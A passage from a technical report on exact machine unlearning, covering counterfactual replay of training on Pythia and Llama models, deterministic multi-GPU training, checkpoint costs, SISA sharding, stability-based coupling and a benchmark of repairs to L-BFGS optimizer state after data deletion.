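The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumptions. It places no conditions on the shape of the loss function or the size of the forget set, unlike many guarantees for approximate methods. The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy, and only experiments can show whether it holds on a particular machine.

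### The tests on three language models

Abdullah X first replayed training without deleting any data. On Pythia 160M, all 162,322,944 parameters and the optimizer state matched the original run bit for bit. Pythia 2.8B, a larger model from the same family, passed the same test.

The replays with deletions were just as exact. They removed the data named in the four requests for Pythia 160M, a random 5% of the training passages for Pythia 2.8B, and, for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a tenth of the examples in TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. Each time, the hashes of the parameters and optimizer state matched those of a separate reference run.

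This goes well beyond the first version of the paper, from August 2025, which showed exact replay only on an ordinary processor (CPU) with a miniature version of GPT-2. The controlled test used a reference run of six steps, two of which contained no retained data. The replay carried out just two updates and matched the reference in every bit. A longer run of 200 steps violated the first assumption because its checkpoint already depended on some of the deleted examples. As a result, the replay did not match the reference, and one parameter ended up 0.029 away from its reference value.

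The newer results still come from single GPUs, with one seed per model. One seed is enough to show that two particular runs are equal, but it is little evidence of how training behaves in general. A more serious limitation is that the replay and the reference share code. If that code mishandled the zero weights, both runs would contain the same mistake and their hashes would still match. The new data store rules out one such error, because a replay cannot train on text that the store no longer contains.

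The experiments tested only single requests and required the developer to install the plan and the log before training. Nobody can add them later to a model trained without them. Abdullah X therefore makes no claim about deleting data from the original training of a frontier model, which would also involve many machines.

### Training on many processors

When many GPUs train one model, each computes part of a sum, and the network connecting them then combines the parts. The order in which the parts are added depends on how many GPUs there are and how the developer divides the work. Rhyner and colleagues found that spreading Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, over four GPUs instead of two changed some of its next-word predictions even before any training. It changed 18 times as many predictions with 4-bit numbers, which make training cheaper, as with the more common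 16-bit format.

The straightforward solution is to keep the same GPUs and the same division of work. According to Rhyner and colleagues, Megatron Core, Nvidia's training library, repeats runs exactly under these conditions and takes only 2% longer. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic kernels for the whole of training, intended mainly for debugging. *DASH* (2026), which presents a faster way to compute part of the gradient deterministically, reports that deterministic training is becoming standard practice in industry. *Jasmine* (2025) gets identical runs on TPUs, Google's AI processors, by using the random number generator in JAX, Google's numerical library. On GPUs, it sometimes needs an extra setting.

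OPEN-1B is the most complete public example of a large reproducible run. Donaghy and colleagues trained this 1.6-billion-parameter language model for about a month on six machines with eight GPUs each. They published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash of the state after every step. Anyone can load a checkpoint onto one suitable computer, such as an Apple laptop, and check a step. The computer processes each of the 48 GPUs' shares of the work in turn and adds the gradients in the same order as the cluster did. The program computes each random number from the seed and the number's position, rather than drawing the numbers in sequence, so they stay the same however the work is divided. These measures made training about five times slower than with ordinary optimized software.

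Rhyner and colleagues note that the OPEN-1B paper reports no replay on a different number of devices. Their system, CertiSum, allows the number of GPUs and their manufacturer to change because it avoids rounding within sums. A machine that keeps three digits can add 3, 4 and 5 in any order without rounding, and the same principle applies to 4-bit numbers. CertiSum writes the terms of a sum as whole multiples of a common unit. Every partial sum fits exactly into the 24 binary digits that the hardware keeps if the absolute values of those whole numbers add up to less than 2^24 and the unit is within range. In tests on Qwen3-8B, this precision was enough for 99.2% of matrix multiplication outputs. When CertiSum cannot confirm that a result is exact, it uses a slower exact method. Over 200 training steps, the learner states were identical on AMD and Nvidia GPUs.

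Neither team deleted any data, and doing so would raise new problems in a run like OPEN-1B's. Its data program joins documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens (words or pieces of words). Removing a document would shift the boundaries of later windows, so a slot-preserving replay would need a dummy of exactly the same length. If the model allows attention between documents, leaving the deleted tokens in place with zero weight would not fully remove their influence. The model would still use the deleted text as context when processing retained documents later in the same window, so their gradients would depend on it.

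Hardware faults can also prevent an exact replay. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes a tool that compares two training runs operation by operation and finds the first point at which their bits differ. ByteDance has used it to diagnose over twenty problems in its own training runs, including faults that silently corrupted data. A log of seeds and learning rates doesn't record such a fault, so a replay would compute the correct number where the original run had a wrong one. The resulting model might be better, but the deletion would not be the only reason it differed from the original model. Replaying the run without deleting any data would reveal the discrepancy.

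### Restarts that skip batches

Developers of large models also return to checkpoints and skip data to get past loss spikes, which are sudden rises in the loss during training. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's researchers saw roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model presented in 2022. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. This is the same operation as counterfactual replay with one batch as the forget set, but its purpose isn't deletion, so the skipped data may be used again later. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that the developers of the Ling models skip the update at a spike and mix the same examples into later batches.

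Skipping a batch does not always cure the instability. In an experiment described in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers restored an earlier optimizer state and skipped every batch with an unusually high loss. More spikes followed, so they suspected the model's parameters and optimizer memory more than any individual batch.

Restarts complicate the history that a replay has to follow. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training a model with 375 billion parameters. After a spike, the run usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, but 40 times it went back further, once by 4,217 steps. At one point it resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times and got past the trouble only after an engineer chose an earlier one. Updates on the abandoned branches do not contribute to the final parameters, so a replay should follow only the branch that survived, and the developer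 has to record which one that was.

The decision to restart can depend on the deleted data. *COPUS* notes that the developers of OPT, another large language model, lowered the learning rate before restarting after instabilities. Suppose a passage helped cause a spike, engineers lowered the learning rate in response, and someone later asks the developer to delete the passage. A replay with the recorded learning rates would omit the passage but still use the lower rate. As with the customers whose choices depended on earlier recommendations, the developer must decide whether the counterfactual should preserve this effect of the deleted data. It may be impossible to reconstruct what the engineers would have done without the passage.

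### What stays on disk

Abdullah X verified that the new data store lacked the deleted rows, but this check covers only the store that the replay reads. The deleted text may survive in the original source files, backups and caches, and the affected checkpoints and the deleted rows' identifiers remain.

Old checkpoints can reveal deleted data. In the toy example from the previous section, the event that used the 10 moved w from 1 to 5.5. Anyone who has both values and knows that each event moves w halfway to its number can work out that the number was 2 × 5.5 − 1 = 10. Recovering an unknown passage this way from a neural network would be far harder, especially from checkpoints 250 steps apart. But someone with a clean checkpoint, the plan and the rest of the data could test a guess by inserting the suspected passage, replaying the training deterministically and comparing the result with the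 old checkpoint. A match would confirm the guess, and a saved hash of the old state would work as well as the checkpoint. After a deletion, the developer therefore has reason to remove the old checkpoints and hashes too, even though this removes evidence of how the original model was trained.

The order of these steps is disputed. Song, Yang and colleagues, in *Synthetic Forgetting Without Access*, argue that a company must irreversibly erase the data before it starts unlearning. They cite the duty in Article 17(1) of the GDPR to erase "without undue delay", and warn that the unlearning process could otherwise create new copies. Newatia, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, accept that the GDPR permits a company to keep the data temporarily for this purpose, but they also favour immediate erasure. They divide the danger to a person at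 time t into two parts:

R(t) = R_D(t) + R_M(t)

R_D is the risk from the stored data, such as a break-in, and R_M is the risk from the trained model, such as an attacker reconstructing the data from its parameters. Both accumulate while the company waits, and companies often collect deletion requests for months before processing them together. Immediately erasing the stored data ends R_D if every copy is erased, but R_M remains until a new model replaces the old one.

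"Without undue delay" leaves some room for a waiting period, so Song and colleagues' strict order seems to protect the person concerned more than the text of the law clearly requires. Counterfactual replay can follow that order anyway, because it needs only the identifiers of the deleted examples. An approximate method that takes gradient steps on the forget set needs the text itself. Newatia and colleagues avoid this by saving the gradient of the loss on the whole dataset at the end of training. They later subtract the gradient on the retain set, which leaves the gradient on the forget set.

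Once the developer erases the text, they can no longer replay the original run on its full data, which is the most direct test of whether the log and the machine can reproduce that run. The developer therefore has to run this test before the first deletion request arrives.

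## What replay costs

How much computation a replay takes depends mainly on when training first used any of the deleted data, because the program has to repeat everything from that point on. A request to delete many examples usually includes one that was used near the beginning of training.

### The share of a run that must be repeated

Suppose a run goes through its data once, in T positions, and m of those positions, scattered at random, hold examples to delete. Let K be the earliest of them. Abdullah X takes the average of K from a standard result:

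E[K] = (T + 1) / (m + 1)

To see why, we can arrange the run's positions in a circle and add one extra position to mark the start. The start and the m deleted positions divide the circle into m + 1 gaps. By symmetry, every gap has the same average length, (T + 1)/(m + 1), and K is the length of the gap after the start.

With a checkpoint immediately before K, the replay covers T − K + 1 positions. As a share of the run, this is on average

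(T + 1 − E[K]) / T = (T + 1)m / (T(m + 1)) ≈ m / (m + 1)

Deleting data at one random position therefore requires replaying about 50% of the run on average. That share rises to 95.2% for 20 positions, 99.5% for 203 and 99.9% for 1,013. With 20 positions, the chance of skipping at least a tenth of the run is about 12%, since all 20 would have to fall in the last nine tenths.

Shrinking the forget set hardly shortens a replay. In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each example influenced the model and remove those with little influence from the forget set before unlearning starts. This made several approximate methods up to about 50% faster. But a replay with 101 scattered positions instead of 203 would still repeat 99.0% of the training run rather than 99.5%, and it would no longer exactly delete everything requested.

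Training for several epochs makes replay more expensive. Every example appears somewhere in the first epoch, so the replay can save only the part of that epoch before the earliest deleted example. With E epochs, the expected share is about

1 − 1 / (E(m + 1))

Deleting even one example from a five-epoch run requires replaying about 90% of the run on average. Abdullah X's run on TOFU had five epochs, and the deletion request covered 400 of its 4,000 examples. On average, the earliest of 400 deleted examples comes about tenth in the run's 20,000 positions, and the actual replay started from the beginning.

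Replay takes much less compute when the deleted data appeared late in training. In the Pythia 160M run, deleting the 203 passages from the late part of training required repeating 40.8% of the steps, less than half of what the same number of passages at random positions would need. A developer can therefore reduce replay by training last on the data that people are most likely to withdraw, such as text under a licence that will expire. With several epochs, those data would also have to stay out of the early ones.

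### Measured times and storage

The three deletions that Abdullah X timed were all scattered, and all three replays started from the beginning.

| Model | Original run | Replay without deletion | Replay with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 370 s | 320 s | 311 s |
| Pythia 2.8B | 3,183 s | 3,192 s | 3,136 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,723 s | 1,720 s | 1,715 s |

For Pythia 2.8B, the replay was 1.5% faster than the original run. That difference may be due to chance, because the separate reference run did the same calculations in 2,979 seconds. The speedup seems larger for Pythia 160M, but its replay without any deletion was almost as fast, so the deletion does not explain the speedup. Leaving out a passage saves little work in a slot-preserving replay, because the network processes a dummy in a mixed batch just as it processed the passage.

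The records that make replay possible, the log and the manifest, take up almost no space. For Pythia 2.8B, they total 4.1 megabytes, or 0.037% of the size of one 11.1-gigabyte checkpoint. The figure is 0.2% for Pythia 160M and 0.019% for Llama 3.2 1B. Nearly all the storage goes to checkpoints, and the developer decides how many to keep.

### How many checkpoints to keep

If the program saves a checkpoint every s steps, a replay starts on average about s/2 steps earlier than necessary. The following table gives the figures for a run the size of Pythia 2.8B's, with 1,266 steps and 11.1 gigabytes per checkpoint. The calculations in this subsection are this report's own and assume that deleted passages fall in random steps.

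| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Expected replay, 1 deletion | Expected replay, 20 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6 | 67 GB | 59.8% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 26 | 289 GB | 52.0% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 127 | 1,410 GB | 50.4% | 95.6% |

For a single deletion, reducing the checkpoint interval from 250 steps to 50 is a reasonable tradeoff, but reducing it to 10 is not. For 20 scattered deletions, even twenty times the storage shortens the replay by only about four percentage points.

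Saving more states is more worthwhile for longer runs, because the computation grows with every step while the size of a checkpoint stays the same. Bourtoule and colleagues argue for saving more states because storage is cheap compared with GPU time, but for a short run, a month of storage can cost about as much as training again from the start. At the price they quote for Google's cloud, $0.026 per gigabyte per month, the six checkpoints in the first row cost about $1.73 a month to store. If an Nvidia A100 rents for $2 an hour (an assumed price), the whole 53-minute run costs about $1.77.

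More generally, let N be the number of steps, c the monthly cost of keeping one checkpoint, p the cost of computing one step and R the number of replays per month. The part of the monthly bill that depends on the spacing is

cN/s + Rps/2

This is smallest at s = √(2cN/(Rp)). Requests would have to become four times as frequent before it paid to halve the spacing.

*Edge Unlearning is Not "on Edge"!* (2024) considers small devices that can store only a fixed number of checkpoints. Overwriting the oldest checkpoint keeps the newest ones available, which works well for deleting recent data. But if the data is older, every remaining checkpoint may have been trained on it, and training then has to start over. The paper proposes a different replacement rule, inspired by the Fibonacci sequence.

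### Repeated requests

Suppose ten people, one after another, each ask a developer to delete one random example from a one-pass run. Handling each request as it arrives takes ten replays that average half the run each, or five full runs in total. If the developer waits and handles all ten together, one replay of about 91% of the run is enough, but the old model stays in use longer.

Serving deletion requests separately also means replacing checkpoints. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, and passage A first appears in step 600 and passage B in step 900. A's owner asks first, so the program replays from step 500 without A. When B's owner asks later, the program can't reuse the original checkpoint from step 750, even though it precedes B, because the original run had already trained on A by then.

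The first replay therefore has to save new checkpoints at steps 750, 1,000 and 1,250 to replace the old ones, and the second replay has to skip both passages. Saving the new checkpoints requires no extra training, since the first replay passes through those steps anyway.

### SISA: keeping the data apart

Counterfactual replay leaves the training method largely unchanged, but developers can reduce the computation exact deletion requires by changing that method. One example is the sharding scheme in Bourtoule and colleagues' SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) design, which trains a separate model on each shard of the data. The models exchange no updates during training, so with S shards, a single deletion requires retraining on only 1/S of the data.

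Slicing also avoids part of that retraining. The program divides each shard into R slices and trains in stages, first on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on up to all R. It saves the model's state before adding each slice. To delete a record from slice r, it returns to the state saved before it added slice r and resumes training without the record.

The saving follows from a short calculation. Stage i uses i slices, so its cost is proportional to i if all stages have the same number of epochs. The program has to repeat stage i if the record is in one of the first i slices, which has probability i/R. The expected share of the shard's training is then

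(1·1/R + 2·2/R + … + R·R/R) / (1 + 2 + … + R) = 2/3 + 1/(3R)

With many slices, the share of training that must be repeated after a single deletion approaches two thirds. An ordinary five-epoch run requires repeating about 90% because the first epoch uses every example. Sliced training also repeats its examples, but it introduces some of them late, so replay for those can start from a late checkpoint saved before they were used.

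Sharding helps less when a batch contains many deletion requests. If K requests are spread at random over S shards, a given shard receives none of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^K, so the share of the data to retrain on is about 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K. With 20 shards, that share is 5% for one request, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore conclude that sharding stops giving a useful speed-up at about three requests per shard.

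They tested 20 shards of 50 slices each on shopping records (Purchase), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of a thousand kinds of object (ImageNet). The speed-ups are relative to retraining one ordinary model on all the retained data.

| Dataset | Requests | Speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
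| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet loss is measured in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. The loss is large because each model trains on too few pictures of each class. With twenty shards, each ImageNet shard has about 64 pictures per class, compared with about 3,000 per class in each SVHN shard.

Starting from a model already trained on public data reduces the accuracy lost to sharding. When Bourtoule and colleagues adapted an ImageNet network to CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using ten shards lowered top-5 accuracy by less than one point and ordinary accuracy by about four. However, sharding then reduces retraining only for deletions from the adaptation data, because the public data influenced the starting point of every shard.

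A developer who knows which people are more likely to request deletion can also put their records into a few small shards. In a simulation with three countries whose residents made requests at different rates, this reduced the expected amount of retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that it may also make predictions less fair, because the people who request deletion may come from groups that a model disadvantages.

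SISA's deletions are exact relative to SISA's own training on the retained data. The reference model is therefore another ensemble, with the same loss of accuracy, rather than the single model that ordinary training would give. To extend the guarantee to adaptive requests, Gupta and colleagues draw each shard independently, so a record can belong to several.

This sharded design is a poor fit for large language models. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, notes that more shards reduce the computation needed for each deletion but leave the developer with more models to train and maintain. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls the overhead prohibitive at the scale of language models.

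*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) achieves isolation at that scale, but for whole datasets instead of single records. Each data owner trains a separate part of the network, called an expert, alongside a frozen model trained on public text. A router then chooses which experts process each word. Removing an owner's expert and its entry in the router removes the owner's data without retraining. Shi and colleagues tested models with up to 37 billion parameters and seven datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts. Deleting a single Reddit post would still require retraining the Reddit expert.

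### Stability and coupling

Exact deletion only requires a model drawn from the same distribution as retrained models, so it may sometimes be acceptable to keep the old model unchanged. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (Ullah, Mai and colleagues, 2021) uses this to avoid most retraining.

Suppose a random training program can produce only three models:

| Model | Probability with the record | Probability without it |
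|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 30% |

Suppose training produces model A, B or C with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, and would produce them with probabilities 40%, 30% and 30% without the deleted record. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes, which here is 10 percentage points. After a deletion request, the developer keeps the old model if it is B or C. If it is A, the developer keeps it with probability 80% and otherwise switches to C. The final probabilities then match those of training without the record, but the model changes only 10% of the time.

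A rule that links draws from two distributions in this way is called a coupling. Under any coupling, the probability that the model changes is at least the total variation distance between the two distributions. Ullah and colleagues call a training program ρ-TV-stable if adding or removing any one record moves its output distribution by at most ρ in this distance. In principle, a developer with such a program needs to recompute the model for only a fraction ρ of deletion requests.

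Their simpler algorithm is ordinary minibatch training in which every batch is a fresh random sample of the data. When a deletion request arrives, the program checks whether any batch contained the record. If none did, the model stays as it is; otherwise, the program restores the state from before the first such batch and resumes training with new random batches.

The saving arises because training never uses most of the records. With the settings that Ullah and colleagues choose for n records, the whole run draws only about ρn examples. A language model trained on every document at least once does not get this saving.

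Their other algorithm can keep a model even when training did use the record. It adds random noise from a bell curve of width σ to every gradient and saves the result. To delete a record, it works through the saved steps in order:

1. If the batch did not contain the record, go on to the next step.
2. If it did, put another random example in the record's place and correct the old gradient g to the new one, g′. This takes only two gradient calculations, one for each of the swapped examples.
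3. Take the saved noisy gradient ξ, which came from a bell curve centred on g, and divide its probability density under the curve centred on g′ by its density under the old curve.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is no larger than that ratio, keep ξ. The parameters after the step then stay as they were, and the check moves on.
5. Otherwise, replace ξ by its mirror image, g + g′ − ξ, take the step with that value and retrain from there on the remaining data.

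For a one-parameter example, let g be 2, g′ be 3 and ξ be 1.5. With σ = 2, the ratio is 0.78, so the old step has a 78% chance of being kept. If the check fails, the new noisy gradient is 3.5. With σ = 0.5, the ratio is 0.02. Averaged over all values of ξ, the check fails 20% of the time when σ = 2 and 68% of the time when σ = 0.5.

More noise therefore means less retraining but a less accurate model. For convex problems, whose loss has no misleading local minima, Ullah and colleagues bound how far the average loss lies above the lowest possible. Leaving out constants, and writing d for the number of parameters, the bound is

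min{ 1/√(ρn), (√d/(ρn))^{4/5} }

Recomputing for 1% of requests instead of all of them makes the first term ten times as large. Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because every ρ-TV-stable method provably has an error of at least the order of 1/(ρn) on some dataset. The upper and lower bounds on error don't match, and the step-by-step coupling also triggers retraining more often than an ideal one would. Deletion remains exact for neural networks, but the accuracy bound doesn't apply to them.

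In one experiment, researchers trained a simple classifier on 60,000 handwritten digits and then processed 300 deletions and 300 insertions. A small amount of noise (σ = 0.1) reduced the number of retrainings by much more than it reduced accuracy. The run used 200 batches of 50 images, so even without noise it would not have used about 85% of the images.

The noisy algorithm has to store the parameters, gradient and noise of every step, which would take many terabytes for the 1,266 steps of the Pythia 2.8B run. But it handles repeated deletion requests without a separate rule for checkpoints, because Ullah and colleagues require both the model and the stored records to have the distribution they would have had after fresh training. The next deletion can therefore use those records.

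Nguyen-Tang and Arora extended the method to reinforcement learning, where a deletion after T episodes takes an expected fraction ρ√(ln T) of the computation needed to retrain. With ρ = 0.01 and a million episodes, that is about 3.7%. In exchange, the method increases regret, the total reward lost compared with always acting optimally, by an amount that grows in proportion to 1/ρ. Their lower bound shows that no stable method can avoid this growth.

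### Replay as a research yardstick

A company that uses replay to serve deletion requests has to repeat the training of a full-size model for every batch of requests. A researcher testing faster methods can use a small model, and needs only one reference model for each trained model and forget set, however many methods are compared with it.

*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) reports that retraining its image classifiers from scratch took 701 seconds on CIFAR-100 and 485 seconds on CIFAR-10, while the fastest approximate method took 7.8 and 5.1 seconds. Several jobs shared the GPU, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. A ninetyfold difference matters to a company with a steady stream of deletion requests, but a researcher can easily wait twelve minutes for a reference model. Even for Pythia 2.8B, the replay took less than an hour on one GPU.

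Replay takes more computation if the evaluation needs many retrained models with different seeds, although these can train in parallel. Researchers can reduce the computation by choosing a forget set from late in the run, but a method that succeeds on late data may still fail on data from the beginning. For comparisons, Stewart counts replayed events and additional gradient calculations as well as measuring time in seconds, because the counts do not depend on the machine's speed.

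For the largest language models, even one reference run may be infeasible. Yoon, Jun and No, in *Position* (2026), accept that retraining such a model is often too expensive, and that the original training program or the records of its data may no longer be available. They still define unlearning by the retrained model, because the difficulty of producing that model does not change the goal. They ask researchers who lack a retrained model to justify a substitute, or to describe their aim as something else, such as preventing the model from disclosing the information.

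## Measuring distance in the whole learner state

Abdullah X compared hashes of both the parameters and the optimizer state. Most faster methods correct only the parameters, so a corrected model may match the reference model at first but diverge from it once training resumes.

The one-parameter model shows how this happens. Let each event with number a change the momentum m and the parameter w as follows:

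m′ = 0.5m + (a − w),  w′ = w + 0.5m′

Two learners are both at w = 2.5, one with momentum 0 and the other with momentum 1. The next four events all use the number 4.

| | Started with momentum 0 | Started with momentum 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | w = 2.5, m = 0 | w = 2.5, m = 1 |
| Event 1 | w = 3.25, m = 1.5 | w = 3.5, m = 2 |
| Event 2 | w = 4, m = 1.5 | w = 4.25, m = 1.5 |
| Event 3 | w = 4.375, m = 0.75 | w = 4.5, m = 0.5 |
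| Event 4 | w = 4.375, m = 0 | w = 4.375, m = −0.25 |

By the second event, the difference between the learners has moved entirely from the momentum to the parameter, and by the fourth it has moved back. Someone who compared only the parameters would find the learners identical at the start and at the end, even though their parameters would differ after the next event in both cases.

### An optimizer that remembers curvature

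Stewart studied this problem in online L-BFGS, an optimizer with a more elaborate memory than momentum. A gradient gives the downhill direction, but the distance to the minimum also depends on the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. If the loss is 2(w − a)², the gradient is 4(w − a) and the curvature is 4. Dividing the gradient by 4 gives a step that lands exactly on the minimum.

With many parameters, the curvature is a matrix, the Hessian, with one entry for every pair of parameters. A model with 25 parameters has 625 entries, and Pythia 160M would have about 26 million billion. L-BFGS therefore estimates the curvature from its own recent steps. After each step it saves a curvature pair (v, r), where v is the change in the parameters and r is the resulting change in the gradient. If a parameter moves by 0.5 and its gradient changes by 2, the curvature is 4.

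*Global Convergence of Online Limited Memory BFGS* (Mokhtari and Ribeiro, 2014) describes the online version, which learns from a stream of small samples. It computes both gradients in r on the same sample and keeps only the latest τ pairs, because older ones are probably a poor guide to the curvature at the current position. To turn a gradient into a step, the program goes through the pairs from newest to oldest, subtracting a multiple of each r. It rescales the result, then goes back from oldest to newest, adding a multiple of each v. This multiplies the gradient by an estimate H of the inverse Hessian without building the matrix, and takes about 4τ multiplications per parameter.

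The learner state is then (w, Z), where Z is the list of stored pairs. The next step depends on both because the program computes the gradient at w and transforms it with Z.

### Stewart's benchmark

The main experiment compares ways of repairing this state after a deletion:

1. Train the optimizer on a prefix of 500 events.
2. Choose five of those events to delete: the most recent, a random selection, or those with large gradients.
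3. Replay the prefix without them to obtain the counterfactual state.
4. Apply each repair separately to the trained state.
5. Continue training every repaired learner and the counterfactual one on the same 4,500 further events, measuring the distance between them at each step.

The data are synthetic, and the models have 25 parameters. On the quadratic stream, each loss is a 25-dimensional version of the toy loss, with a minimum that slowly drifts. On the logistic stream, the model learns to sort random points into two classes, with a penalty on large weights. The 108 configurations vary the stream, the memory size (5, 10 or 20 pairs), the choice of deletions, the amount of drift, the random seed and how much the curvature differs between directions.

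Write w̃ and Z̃ for the repaired learner's parameters and memory, and w\* and Z\* for the counterfactual ones. The parameter error is the ordinary distance

E_w = ‖w̃ − w\*‖

A comparison of the memories pair by pair would be misleading, because different pairs can represent the same curvature. In one dimension, (1, 4) and (0.5, 2) both give a curvature of 4. Stewart therefore compares what the memories do to 32 fixed vectors q_j of length one. The memory-operator error is

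E_Z = √( (1/32) · Σ_j ‖H_Z̃ q_j − H_Z\* q_j‖² )

The combined state error is E = E_w + λE_Z, with λ = 1. The cumulative future error is the sum of E at the moment of deletion and after each of the 4,500 later events. The update-direction error is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two learners' next steps. It is 0 when the steps point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. It ignores the steps' lengths, so it would be zero for the first steps in the momentum example, 0.75 and 1.

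With λ = 1, the combined error consists mostly of parameter error. When the developer does nothing, the median parameter error at deletion is 185.5 and the median memory error is 0.122. A wrong memory matters mainly because it produces wrong steps and therefore wrong parameters later, which add to the cumulative error.

### What the repairs achieved

The interventions differ in which half of the state they change.

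| Intervention | Parameters | Curvature memory |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | unchanged | unchanged |
| Parameter-only | one Newton step to remove the deleted data | unchanged |
| Pair drop | unchanged | without the pairs from deleted events |
| Full memory reset | unchanged | empty |
| Retain fine-tuning | further training on retained data | further training on retained data |
| Drop and refill | reset, then retrained on the remaining stream | reset, then rebuilt from the remaining stream |
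| Window replay | recomputed from the last τ or 5τ events | recomputed from the same events |

Parameter-only correction resembles an earlier method for the same optimizer, proposed in *Mo' Memory, Mo' Problems* (Stewart, 2025). That method computes the gradient on the deleted item, uses the curvature memory to turn that gradient into a step, takes the step in reverse and adds random noise. Editing the memory itself is optional.

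The next table gives Stewart's results over all 108 configurations. Full counterfactual replay has zero error by definition. All columns show medians except the one marked as a mean.

| Intervention | Parameter error at deletion | Memory error at deletion | Cumulative error | Cumulative error, mean | Final state error | Cumulative direction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 185.5 | 0.122 | 444,022 | 16.9 million | 153.5 | 416 |
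| Parameter-only | 100.2 | 0.122 | 436,636 | 56.2 million | 106.7 | 411 |
| Pair drop | 185.5 | 0.014 | 448,283 | 15.9 million | 45.6 | 419 |
| Full memory reset | 185.5 | 8.330 | 445,063 | 15.3 million | 174.5 | 431 |
| Retain fine-tuning | 135.3 | 0.043 | 424,588 | 15.4 million | 102.9 | 380 |
| Drop and refill | 97.9 | 0.043 | 438,526 | 48.0 million | 31.7 | 406 |
| Window replay, τ | 0.007 | 0.002 | 1.07 | 15.6 million | 0.000004 | 0.019 |
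| Window replay, 5τ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.9 million | 0 | 0 |

These medians are hard to interpret because the two streams have very different scales. With no correction, the median cumulative error is 1.14 on the quadratic stream and about 1,013,000 on the logistic one. If each stream supplied half of the configurations, the pooled median of about 444,000 is midway between the largest quadratic error and the smallest logistic one, and may not be close to the error of any run. The short window's median of 1.07 is also misleading, because the short window recovered the counterfactual exactly in a third of the logistic runs, which pulled the pooled median down into the range of the quadratic errors.

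Stewart avoids this problem by dividing a method's cumulative error in each configuration by the error with no correction. A ratio below 1 is an improvement.

| Intervention | Median ratio | Mean ratio | Better than no correction | Exact recovery | Lowest error of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter-only | 0.971 | 16.985 | 57.4% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Pair drop | 1.000 | 1.064 | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
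| Full memory reset | 1.084 | 3.486 | 37.0% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Retain fine-tuning | 1.208 | 3.014 | 36.1% | 0% | 9.3% |
| Drop and refill | 1.310 | 22.908 | 36.1% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Window replay, τ | 1.000 | 0.627 | 46.3% | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Window replay, 5τ | 0.000 | 0.403 | 76.9% | 55.6% | 27.8% |

Parameter-only correction improved on no correction in 62 configurations, usually slightly, but its failures were very large. The overall mean ratio was 17, so even if all 62 had ratios of almost 1, the other 46 must have averaged about 38. A developer who judged the method by its typical result would probably adopt it, unless they were worried about the worst cases.

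Stewart's explanation is that the corrected parameters no longer fit the old curvature memory, so the optimizer turns new gradients into the wrong steps. This is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause. Drop and refill replaces both halves of the state, and its mean ratio is even worse. A cleaner test would give a learner the exact counterfactual parameters and leave only its memory uncorrected, as in the momentum example.

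The ratios also change the ranking of the milder methods. Retain fine-tuning beats no correction in every column of the pooled table, although according to Stewart's summary only the replay methods reduce all the errors at once. Within matched configurations, however, it did worse than no correction more than half the time. Full memory reset reduces the mean cumulative error by 9%, but its mean ratio is 3.5. The mean error depends mostly on the few runs with very large errors, whereas a large relative increase in error raises the mean ratio just as much in a run whose errors are tiny.

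### When replaying a short window is enough

Window replay mostly either recovered the counterfactual exactly or helped little. The longer window recovered it exactly in 60 of the 108 configurations. The mean ratio over all 108 was 0.403, so the ratio in the remaining 48 must average about 0.91, an improvement of only 9%. For the shorter window, the corresponding improvement is 6%.

The benchmark's text reports that the longer window had the lowest error in 40 of the 108 configurations, but the table gives 40 to the shorter window and 30 to the longer one. Ties probably explain the shorter window's higher count in the table. Both windows recovered the counterfactual exactly in the 36 configurations with recent deletions, and the software may have credited all of these ties to the shorter window, which would leave it with only four other wins.

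Stewart doesn't specify whether window replay starts from untrained parameters or from a saved state of the original run, and the meaning of the results depends heavily on which it was. The results suggest a saved state. With τ = 5, the short window has only five events, and no optimizer could go from untrained parameters to the exact result of a 500-event history in five steps. If the program restored the state from just before the window and all the deleted events were inside the window, then window replay was counterfactual replay from a clean checkpoint, and its exact recoveries would follow from the definition. If any deleted event came before the window, the starting state was already contaminated.

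One result is hard to reconcile with this reading. With τ = 20, the longer window covers 100 events, and it recovered the counterfactual exactly in every configuration, including those with random deletions. Five events drawn at random from a prefix of 500 would all fall among the last 100 only about once in 3,400 draws. The effect of older deletions might have faded to nothing on the quadratic stream, but errors persisted for thousands of steps on the logistic stream. The program may have drawn its "random" deletions from a recent part of the prefix, which would fit with the windows of 25 and 50 events recovering the counterfactual exactly only a third of the time. If so, the benchmark provides little evidence about old data.

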